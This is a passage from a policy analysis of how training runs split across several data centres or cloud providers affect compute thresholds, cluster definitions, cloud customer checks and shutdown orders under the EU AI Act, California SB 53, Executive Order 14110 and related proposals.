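A developer could stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could keep a large teacher out of the EU and sell only a student trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines, published later, confirm that the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, although the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher does. Harned doubts that the plan would work, because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities.

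### Sites in several countries

The location of the training sites has little effect on whether the AI Act applies. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including through online access or a free download, even if the company and all its chips are elsewhere. A company outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. If another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer is still responsible unless it has clearly excluded the EU market, in which case the other firm is.

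Conversely, having a training site in the EU does not seem to be enough on its own to bring a model under these rules. A company could do a quarter of its training in France, sell the model only in Asia and have no obligations to the Commission under them. However, the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service the company provides to others.

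New York's act does depend on location. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The Illinois bill uses similar words for its duty to file a disclosure statement. If one of the four sites is in New York and another in Illinois, the developer has arguably developed the model partly in both states, so splitting the run would make more laws apply. This makes no difference to a company that sells its model throughout the United States, since it deploys the model in both states anyway, but it could matter to a company that trains a model for its own use.

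SB 53 has no clause about where training takes place or what connection a developer must have with California. This matters little in practice for the many developers based there, but the courts would have to decide whether the law applies to a foreign company with no office or customers in the state.

None of the four laws is much use against a developer that trains in countries without such rules and keeps the model out of Europe and the United States.

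### Ball's argument against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that training across several data centres could make thresholds unworkable. He already disliked them for other reasons. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies. If lawmakers raise it, they miss efficient models that match older, larger ones. Reasoning models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. These other objections may be right, but they apply equally to a model trained at one site.

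He argued that developers could hide the full scale of a run by dividing it among multiple sites. He was worried about "some other actor" doing this, and not very worried about OpenAI or its main competitors. His example was a rule requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute. Anyone who wanted to avoid such a rule would know exactly how small to make the pieces, and three or four pieces might be enough.

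Ball acknowledged that this might never be possible and that nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres with different owners. Covenant-72B's training run has since done so, but it used about a two-hundredth of the compute at which the American laws apply.

Ball's example does not apply to the four laws, because they place their duties on the developer, who knows about the whole training run. His example concerns a duty on the owner of each facility, who sees only part of the run. A developer that splits a run across four data centres to stay below the limit for customer checks has still trained a frontier model under SB 53, and breaks the law if it ignores the resulting duties.

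### Reliance on the developer's own figures

This reply works only if the developer reports honestly or the authorities can find out some other way. Ball was concerned about concealment, which a legal duty does not prevent. The risk is modest for a well-known company training at its own sites, since its employees, customers or published papers could reveal a false figure. An unknown developer renting from several cloud companies has less reason to fear being caught.

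The EU asks for the most information. A company's notification has to state its estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it. The Commission can also request documents on the computing resources and energy used. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine, but it first has to learn that the model exists and how large the training run was.

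SB 53 does not require a developer to state how much compute it used. Its transparency report covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer that decides its model is below 10^26 operations publishes nothing under the act, and the state receives no calculation to check. The Illinois disclosure statement lists a large developer's offices, owners and contacts, but the bill does not specifically require it to list training sites or compute.

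The penalties also fit Ball's "other actor" poorly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. A start-up with wealthy investors could afford that long before its revenue reached $500 million. It would be a frontier developer that had to publish a transparency report, but the act's fines would not apply to it.

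Illinois's audits will not close this gap, because the auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its framework and the related publication rules. The audit therefore begins with a company that already accepts that the law covers it. Whistleblowers are more promising, because an engineer who schedules the work at all four sites knows the total compute. However, SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so that engineer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

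California's legislature anticipated the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider whether parties other than the developer can verify which developers the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

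## Rules that define a cluster by its location

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a developer's own figures can base its rules on the hardware. Under a cluster threshold, anyone who has enough linked chips must tell the government, even if they never train a model. Such a rule has to define which chips count as one cluster, and the best-known definition required them to be in one data centre.

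### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The Commerce Department could write its own definition of a large cluster. Until it did, the duty covered clusters that met three conditions:

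1. The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
3. They had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order does not define "datacenter", and this affects whether even a single-campus cluster is covered. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s occupied five neighbouring buildings. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, its capacity was 1.29 × 10^20 FLOP/s, an average of 2.6 × 10^19 per building. The cluster was above the threshold if the term means a whole campus, but none of the five buildings came close to it if each counts as a separate data centre.

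"Transitively connected" means that machines can count as connected through other machines. If A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same set even without a direct link between A and C. This suits real networks, where chips reach one another through layers of switches. The order does not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applies to each connection or to the combined connections between two groups of machines. This makes little difference inside a data centre, since each GPU at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, for example, has its own 800 Gbit/s connection. It would matter more between sites, because a long-distance link often bundles many channels.

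The number of chips needed to meet the capacity condition can vary by a factor of four, because the order does not fix the precision or mention sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits per number, so it takes about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. The peak roughly doubles for 8-bit operations and doubles again with sparsity. With both, about 25,000 H100s are enough.

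### Two sites with 60,000 chips each

Suppose a company has two sites with 60,000 H100s each and a link good enough to train one model across both. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, each site has 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and the two together have 1.2 × 10^20.

Under the order, the company has nothing to report, because neither data centre reaches 10^20. If it moved all the chips into one data centre, it would have to report them, even though the chips and the model would be the same. If the order did not require co-location, the company would have to report the two data centres together if the link between them was fast enough.

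A government lawyer could argue for a broader reading, though the drafters probably did not intend it. The order describes a cluster "that has a set of machines" in one data centre, and a two-site cluster contains such a set. If the 10^20 threshold applied to the whole cluster and not to the set, the two-site cluster would count. But almost every cluster contains some machines that share a building, so on this reading the co-location condition would exclude almost nothing.

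In this example, the choice of precision matters as much as location. If operations are counted at 8-bit precision, each site can perform about 1.2 × 10^20 per second, so the company would have to report both sites whether or not they were linked.

Co-location matters less for the largest clusters of 2026 than it did in 2023. Colossus 2 alone is nearly 15 times over the threshold, and each Fairwater site has room for hundreds of thousands of GPUs and could pass it too. Under the order, the government would have learned about both Fairwater sites, but not necessarily that they could work together, because the order required reports on location and capacity but not on links between sites.

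This would not have lasted if Commerce had kept the capacity threshold up to date. The order called for regular updates, and the obvious one was to raise the threshold so that the rule did not cover more and more ordinary clusters. With a threshold of 10^21, two linked sites with 600,000 H100s each would again exceed it only when counted together.

### The same definition for foreign cloud customers

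Under the order, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever they trained it. (The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.) An American developer that used the two sites for a run above the threshold would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

The other test came from the order's instruction that Commerce propose regulations requiring American compute providers to report when a foreign customer trained a model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model counted only if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the three conditions above. Harned pointed out that training on distributed compute might therefore keep a frontier model outside some of the order's requirements.

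A foreign customer could have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP across the two sites without triggering this test. One site alone could have trained a model that met the size threshold for models, even though its cluster was below the threshold for clusters, because 60,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days.

This seems the weakest part of the order's drafting. An American developer had to report its model to the government anyway, but the government might not have been able to require a report from a foreign developer, so the provider's report could have been the only one it received. The wording was only a default for regulations that Commerce still had to propose, so there was time to correct it.

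### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

Commerce first collected information under the order through a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. A company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own may not have received the survey.

BIS then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that dropped the wording about co-location. It would have covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" with more than 10^20 operations per second, not counting sparsity. The two sites, with a combined 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, would therefore have been a reportable cluster if the link between them qualified as such networking.

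It is unclear whether the link would have qualified. BIS's explanation of the rule uses only the term "networking", but the proposed legal text uses "data center networking". The location condition survived in another form if that term means a network inside a data centre, but disappeared if it includes networks between data centres. The proposal defines a dozen terms but not this one.

The proposed rule's higher speed threshold could also have excluded some links between sites. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, dedicated links between campuses carried 200 Gbit/s per port. That speed meets the order's threshold but not the proposed rule's if each port is measured separately, though two ports are enough to meet both if their capacity is added together.

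Other parts of the proposal suited multi-site clusters better. It applied to "developing" a cluster as well as acquiring one, so a company that laid fibre between two existing sites would arguably have had to report the result, even if it bought no chips. It covered American companies and their foreign branches, and did not require the machines to be in the United States. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of anything planned for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days.

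The questions were mostly about models, covering training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, the results of safety tests and other matters of safety or national security. BIS did not list the location and capacity of a cluster, which the order had specifically required, although BIS could have added them.

The burden would have been small. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models or clusters and estimated a combined 5,000 hours of work a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

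President Trump revoked the executive order, including its instruction to write this rule, when he took office in January 2025. BIS had also based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which is still law and lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that BIS's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage". In a 2026 summary of a later agenda, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the rule as completed or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules affecting international trade. Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule.

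### What governments have counted since

No general duty to report AI clusters appears to be in force in the United States. California came close to regulating clusters in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. According to Harned, it used the order's figures for speed and capacity but did not require a cluster to be in a single data centre.

| Text | Location | Link speed | Capacity in operations per second | Status |
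|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | One data centre | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | No single-data-centre condition | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 | Vetoed |
| BIS's proposed rule (2024) | None stated, but "data center networking" | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10^20, without sparsity | Apparently never finalised |

An American order of July 2025 on permits for data centres still uses a location-based definition. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI (Federal Register, 2025). At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus drew in March 2025, a site with 60,000 chips needs 90 MW, so neither of the two sites would qualify. The definition is reasonable for permits, because each site needs its own land and grid connection whatever its chips are used for, but it would be a poor way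 to find out who can train a large model.

American export rules and draft rules have instead counted total chips or computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the number of chips that could go to most countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS announced plans in May 2025 to rescind the rule and not enforce it, Reed Smith (2025) reports. A later draft would have based approval partly on how much computing power the end user requested, according to PYMNTS. Commerce withdrew that draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

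### Other ways to decide which chips belong together

The table shows how the possible tests differ across three versions of the two-site example, all with a capacity threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. In the first column, one company owns both sites and connects them with a fast dedicated link. In the second, it connects them with a slow link and uses low-communication training. In the third, a developer rents the two sites from different owners.

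| Test | Fast link, one owner | Slow link, one owner | Two owners, one developer | What it catches wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | Missed | Missed | Missed | Large sites that only serve users |
| Link above 300 Gbit/s | Caught | Missed | Caught only with a fast link; unclear who reports | Linked sites that never share a job |
| Common ownership | Caught | Caught | Missed | Unrelated sites of one cloud company |
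| Use in one run | Caught | Caught | Caught | Very little |
| Total chips held | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless rented chips count | Spare chips and chips that only serve users |

**Link speed** is a good test for synchronous training. Each link of the three-site Colossus needs 32 Tbit/s, far above either American threshold. With low-communication training, 17 Gbit/s could be enough, and the same hardware would no longer count as one cluster.

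A regulator could lower the speed threshold, but the definition also includes sites connected "transitively". At a few gigabits per second, chains of ordinary connections would join most of the world's large data centres into a single cluster with thousands of owners. Even at 300 Gbit/s, all the sites on Microsoft's AI WAN could count as one cluster while their customers run unrelated jobs. The government would learn little about what anyone could train from a report on such a cluster.

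**Common ownership** avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on the network. A company can tell from its own records which sites to add together, and low-communication training doesn't change which sites count. But a cloud company with 20 sites of 6,000 H100s each would be above the threshold even if it had never run a job across them.

It also misses the developer who rents chips. A test of control could cover that developer if control included the right to decide what the chips work on. The developer in the third column, the only party that knows the two sites work together, would then have to report both. The executive order applied to those who "possess" a cluster, and BIS's proposal to those "coming into possession" of one. Neither text specifies whether a tenant possesses rented chips.

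The **use in one run** test comes closest to what regulators care about and resembles Sastry and colleagues' definition. But the evidence is in the developer's scheduling software. A regulator who knows which chips a run used, and for how long, can also estimate its training compute, so this test adds little to a run threshold. It also loses the main advantage of a cluster threshold, which is that the government learns about the hardware before anyone has planned a run.

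Reinforcement learning makes the test harder to apply, because some sites may only be used to generate attempts at problems. BIS proposed counting reinforcement learning from human feedback as training, which suggests that such a site would be part of the training run.

A rule could instead cover chips that *could* work together on one training run. Pilz and colleagues could not apply this definition from public sources, but a regulator could ask the owner about the network. However, low-communication training lets almost any two well-connected sites train some model together, so this rule would count nearly all of a company's chips.

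A rule can be based on **total chips held** instead of location. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for preventing the development of superintelligence, would require the custodians of AI hardware to report computation figures to a national agency and later to an international one too. The duty falls on the holder, so dividing the hardware among several buildings does not change it.

The drawback is that many companies would report chips that never train anything. That seems tolerable if all they have to do is file a report. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold on training compute as a filter for deciding which models need a closer look, and the same reasoning applies to hardware. A regulator could ask the cloud company with 20 scattered sites how its sites are linked and then take no further action.

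### Memory as well as speed

All these tests still need a measure of size, such as FLOP/s or memory. Each site in a DiLoCo run must hold a full copy of the model, so its memory limits how large a model it can help train.

Counting memory would also catch older chips that a speed threshold can miss. Nvidia sold the A100 with up to 80 gigabytes of memory, as much as a standard H100, but the A100 is less than a third as fast. Seventeen of these A100s have more memory than 16 H100s but less computing capacity than six H100s. The drawback is that companies also need a lot of memory to run finished models for users, so a memory threshold would cover more hardware that isn't used for training.

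In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends thresholds on both memory and compute. The paper's modelling indicates that limits on site size alone leave an enforcement gap, though the modelling extrapolates far beyond any published training run.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The strictest definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

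The treaty would cover any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory (1,280 gigabytes), if at least one of the following is true:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The links between them are faster than 25 Gbit/s.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

Countries would allow such clusters only in monitored facilities. The executive order covered only clusters that met all of its conditions, so an owner could avoid the definition by failing any one of them. Scher and colleagues' definition requires meeting only one condition, so each condition brings in more hardware. Low-communication training can work over links slower than 25 Gbit/s, but chips that train a model together that way would still meet the last condition.

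Sixteen H100s have a capacity of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a six-thousandth of the order's threshold. The treaty's limits on training help explain the low figure. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. A group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do a run that needs approval, but would take impractically long to do a prohibited one.

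A limit this low would affect far more organizations than BIS's 15 companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which many universities and medium-sized businesses could afford. A laboratory with three ordinary servers of eight H100s each would be over the limit. Including that laboratory by mistake would do more harm than it would under a reporting rule, because the laboratory would have to move its servers into a monitored facility or give some of them up.

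Scher and colleagues defend their low limits on training runs by arguing that nobody knows how much training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The case for the 16-chip limit depends on the same judgement. A government that only wants to know who can train frontier models could set a much higher capacity threshold, such as 10^20 FLOP/s, and the treaty's "or" wording would work just as well.

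## Oversight by cloud providers when a run uses several of them

When a developer rents chips, the compute provider has records of the run, because it bills each customer by how many chips they use and for how long. It can also cut a customer off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed giving providers a formal role in AI regulation, similar to the role banks have in preventing money laundering. Providers would protect their customers' models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check that large customers had met their legal duties, and refuse or stop service when the rules required it.

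Oversight by cloud providers appeals to regulators mainly because it gives them a second source of information. California's SB 53 relies on the developer's own count of its training compute, which a regulator could check against a provider's records.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues based their account of providers' records on published privacy policies and on interviews, including six with commercial providers.

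| Record | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
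| Code, training data, details of the model | Normally not | Not applicable |

A provider can roughly estimate a customer's compute from billing records. If a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed, it performs just over 10^26 FLOP. This is an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the customer may have trained several smaller models or used some of the chips to serve its users. Under the proposal, a provider could ask the customer what it did with the chips and compare the answer with the pattern of power use and traffic.

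Providers normally look at a customer's code or data only when they need to keep the cluster running or the law compels them. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and install all the software themselves, which leaves the provider in control of little more than the network. A provider also cannot see what happens on another provider's machines, though it can measure how much data a customer sends to outside addresses.

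### One provider, several providers and structuring

If a customer rents four sites from one provider, the provider can add up the customer's use of all four from its own records, which Heim and colleagues consider relatively straightforward. Their proposal places the duties on the company rather than the individual data centre, so spreading a run over more sites does not weaken the proposal as long as one company operates them all.

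Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres. Their records cover the whole run, but the provider and the developer are the same company, so the records are not an independent check. Heim and colleagues want internal use to count in the same way as a customer's, with inspections or whistleblower schemes to make false reports riskier. They have a similar concern about close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, because both companies gain when the developer makes rapid progress.

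Many developers openly use more than one provider. Anthropic was already working with both Amazon and Google in 2024. Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, found that buyers of compute for generative AI often use several cloud companies or combine a cloud with their own machines. A developer can use several providers without splitting a training run between them. It may train with one company and serve users from another's data centres, or use the second company's chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. If a run does span two providers, each has an accurate record of only its own part, and the developer has to add the parts together.

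Structuring means dividing a training run between cloud providers to avoid a rule. A developer might have several providers run parts of the work at the same time, or have one provider continue training a model that another has partly trained. The chips and the traffic between them can be identical to those of an honest developer with several suppliers, but nobody has told the authorities the run's total compute. Any method that finds divided runs will therefore also find honest ones, and the authorities will need some other way to tell them apart.

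### How many providers structuring would take

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several providers would find it hard to piece together a run that none of them sees whole. They argue that structuring, or splitting a run to stay below a reporting limit, would still be impractical. They say a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, so if a government sets the limit just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would have to split its run among more than ten providers. Finding that many large providers would be difficult, and using them all without attracting attention would be harder still.

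The number of providers needed to keep each one's share of a run below the reporting limit depends on how far the run exceeds that limit. Epoch AI's December 2025 comparison implies that leading models such as Grok 4 used very roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would need about seven providers. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the number will soon be well above ten.

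But a developer can build a model that regulators want to know about without keeping up with the frontier. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP with 2 × 10^26 a year later, and three providers would be enough to conceal the run. A fixed limit therefore makes it harder to conceal a run at the frontier but easier to conceal one that matches last year's frontier.

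The size of providers matters as well as their number. Copenhagen Economics reports more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, ten times the number in Heim and colleagues' argument. To supply a tenth of a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a provider would need about 29,000 H100s or a smaller number of newer chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the H100s would need about 44 MW, which is modest for a site in 2026, and they would have about 2% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2. More companies can probably offer this much compute than in 2024, but they would also need to have it available at the same time.

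Heim and Pilz believe that only around a dozen companies can supply the compute for a frontier model. If so, a developer who needed more than ten providers would have to use nearly all of them. The efficiency loss that Epoch AI calculated for low-communication training would raise the number needed from ten to about 18. The estimate is convincing for a run far above the limit, but a run only two or three times the limit would need just a few providers.

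### The case that authorities could detect it

Seferis and Fist argue that structuring is probably detectable even when it involves only a few providers. Their case rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the chips, time, traffic and similar details of each job.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central authority.
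- The developer wants the finished model within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist would count it as a success if evading detection took a determined developer three years or more, since the model would be out of date by then. They do not expect to stop such a developer from ever training a model.

Under one method, each provider first flags any job whose total compute, speed or links between servers suggest that it might be training. An authority then examines all of a customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, as well as jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined compute or the average speed is too high, the authority investigates.

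Considering how fast a customer computes, as well as the total, helps to catch a run before it is complete, but it also flags many more customers. A developer with three years to reach 10^26 FLOP needs only about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the authority would have to check anyone with more than that. For the first filter, Seferis and Fist suggest a total of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s reach in about a month. They prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs, and they expect the cost of inspections to be bearable because few companies can afford frontier training. But far more companies can afford 1,000 chips for a month, and many of them only run finished models for users.

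Providers could usually detect the traffic between them easily. The three-site example with a model of 3 trillion parameters needed about 17 Gbit/s on each link, even with low-communication training. Over 100 days, that comes to about 18 petabytes in each direction. Providers already meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and sometimes charge for it. Seferis and Fist treat any such exchange as suspicious, on the grounds that a training run has no reason to send data outside. That assumption was more reasonable when developers trained each model in one place, because a developer that openly trains with two providers would now be flagged too.

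Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if developers learn to train parts of a large model with almost no communication, though they knew of no test of this near frontier scale. Kryś and colleagues are less confident that the method works even in the ordinary case. They note that INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and they expect that a developer could disguise such patterns.

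The assumption about identity is probably the weakest. The method collects the jobs of one customer at a time, so it never adds up the jobs of two customers who appear unrelated. Seferis and Fist consider the names, billing addresses and payment details that providers already hold to be enough, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information. For large customers, they suggest the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company.

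Seferis and Fist argue carefully, but they did not test the method on real or simulated jobs. The method also depends on reporting between providers, which they acknowledge exists only in part.

### The state of customer-identification rules

The United States has been considering identity checks for cloud customers since before the current concern about AI. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Biden's order of October 2023 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

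Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. Each American provider would have had to run a "Customer Identification Program", ensure its foreign resellers did the same, and tell Commerce how the programme worked. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* calls the duties significant. Critics had already objected that checks on every foreign customer would invade privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage while doing little to prevent cyberattacks.

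The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an AI policy database, describes it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks also rest on an order Trump issued in 2021.

Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have left a large gap because it covered only foreign customers. An American developer that split a run among three American providers would have faced no identity check. Heim and colleagues recommended including domestic customers but limiting the checks to those who use enough compute for frontier AI, which would affect far fewer people.

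A narrower check has been in force since 19 November 2026 as part of an export rule aimed at the rental of advanced chips by companies from China and other embargoed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether the customers of foreign data centres include such companies. If a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

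The new rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which the cluster definition in Biden's order does not do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This description clearly fits one company with several sites, but it is less clear whether it would cover two unrelated providers connected only by a shared customer. The check also does not apply to an American or European developer that trains a model for its own use.

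### Ways to combine the records

A developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three providers to stay below a limit of 10^26 FLOP. To find the run, an authority would need to know the size of each part, that all three parts belong to the same customer, and that they served the same run.

**Reports to one authority** would show it the size of each part of the run. To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That works when a customer breaks a rule with one provider, but none of the three providers here has grounds for suspicion, so they would have to report routinely on jobs well below the legal limit. One option, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Egan and Heim, is for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at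 set fractions of the limit. A warning at a tenth of the limit would alert the authority to all three parts of this run.

The main drawback of sharing records between providers is that it can expose trade secrets. Competitors can tell from a record of a company's compute use when it is training a new model and roughly how large the model is. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so Anthropic would have good reason to object if providers sent such records to one another. Direct exchange might also break competition law. Sending the records to a public authority instead would avoid the worst of these problems, but the authority would have to protect a very sensitive collection of data.

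A common customer identifier would show that the three accounts belong to the same customer. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers in place of legal names. This would give customers only modest privacy, because so few of them use tens of thousands of chips that anyone in the industry could guess who they were. Companies with the same ultimate owner would also have to share one identifier, or a developer could obtain three through three subsidiaries. Somebody would have to check company ownership in many countries, whose records vary in quality.

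**A duty on the developer to declare all its providers** would cost the least. The developer already knows the run's total compute and could file it with a list of the three companies, each of which would confirm its own part. Heim and colleagues propose something similar for a single provider. Before granting access to enough chips for a large run, the provider could ask the customer for proof that it had notified the government. A declaration would also separate an honest developer with several suppliers from one that splits a run to avoid the limit, but exposing a false declaration would take further evidence. If the developer left out one of the three companies, the other two would confirm 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run would appear to be below the limit. Routine reports from providers would reveal the omission, so the two remedies work best together.

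Cloud providers can total a customer's chips, hours and traffic without reading the customer's data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, warns of significant constitutional problems in the United States if oversight depends on access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build ways of decrypting it. Totals avoid that problem, but they cannot prove that several jobs trained the same model. Heim and colleagues hope that security features in newer chips will eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, though nobody had fully tested the technique in commercial use when they wrote.

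All three remedies also apply only within one country unless governments cooperate. One large provider outside the scheme could supply the missing part of a run, and customers who disliked the scheme could switch to that provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's home country, which would share some of the information with its allies. They also propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering.

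### What a shutdown order must reach

Providers can already suspend an account, slow a job or reduce the number of chips it uses. The legal power to make them do so is much less developed. The American proposals of 2023 and 2024 would have let the government restrict foreign customers or whole jurisdictions with a record of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a training run because the finished model might be dangerous.

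If one provider hosts the entire run, suspending the account stops it. If three providers each host a third of the chips, an order to one of them removes only that third, and whether the run can continue depends on the training software.

In a basic synchronous run, the remaining chips wait for updates that never arrive, and training halts. The developer can restart from a saved copy of the model on the other two sites. If the sites formed a pipeline, the developer must first load the missing layers elsewhere. Newer synchronous systems at Google and Meta shorten the pause to between tens of seconds and a few minutes. Both companies designed these systems to cope with faults, but losing chips to a legal order would affect the software in much the same way.

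A decoupled run may not pause at all when one provider stops. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo can continue with a single working group of chips. Suppose one of three equal providers obeys an order to stop halfway through a 100-day run. If speed falls in proportion to the number of chips, the remaining work takes 75 days instead of 50, a delay of 25 days.

An effective order therefore has to reach the developer and every provider at about the same time and cover stored copies of the model. With data parallelism, each site holds all the weights, so the last site still running could continue the training alone. A developer with a saved copy could also sign up with a fourth provider, which would have no reason to refuse unless it knew about the order. To enforce the order, the authority needs the same list of providers and customer identifier that it needs to detect structuring.

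Stopping the program that coordinates the run would help in some cases. In a Decoupled DiLoCo run, this program is called the syncer, and without it the groups could no longer share what they had learned. But the syncer needs no AI chips, so the developer could probably start another one elsewhere.

Decentralised training could remove even these targets. In the peer-to-peer designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, participants coordinate among themselves and newcomers get instructions from existing participants. Fully decentralised runs were still hypothetical in 2025. An authority facing one could only order individual owners to disconnect their chips, and the network could replace those with chips from anyone willing to join.

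## Export controls on chips that can be pooled at a distance

Export controls apply when a company ships chips to a buyer in another country, before a training run begins. Whether the shipment needs an American licence usually depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it, not on how many other chips it will be connected to.

The rules measure a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and an H100 about 15,800. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same at either precision. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in Biden's reporting order.

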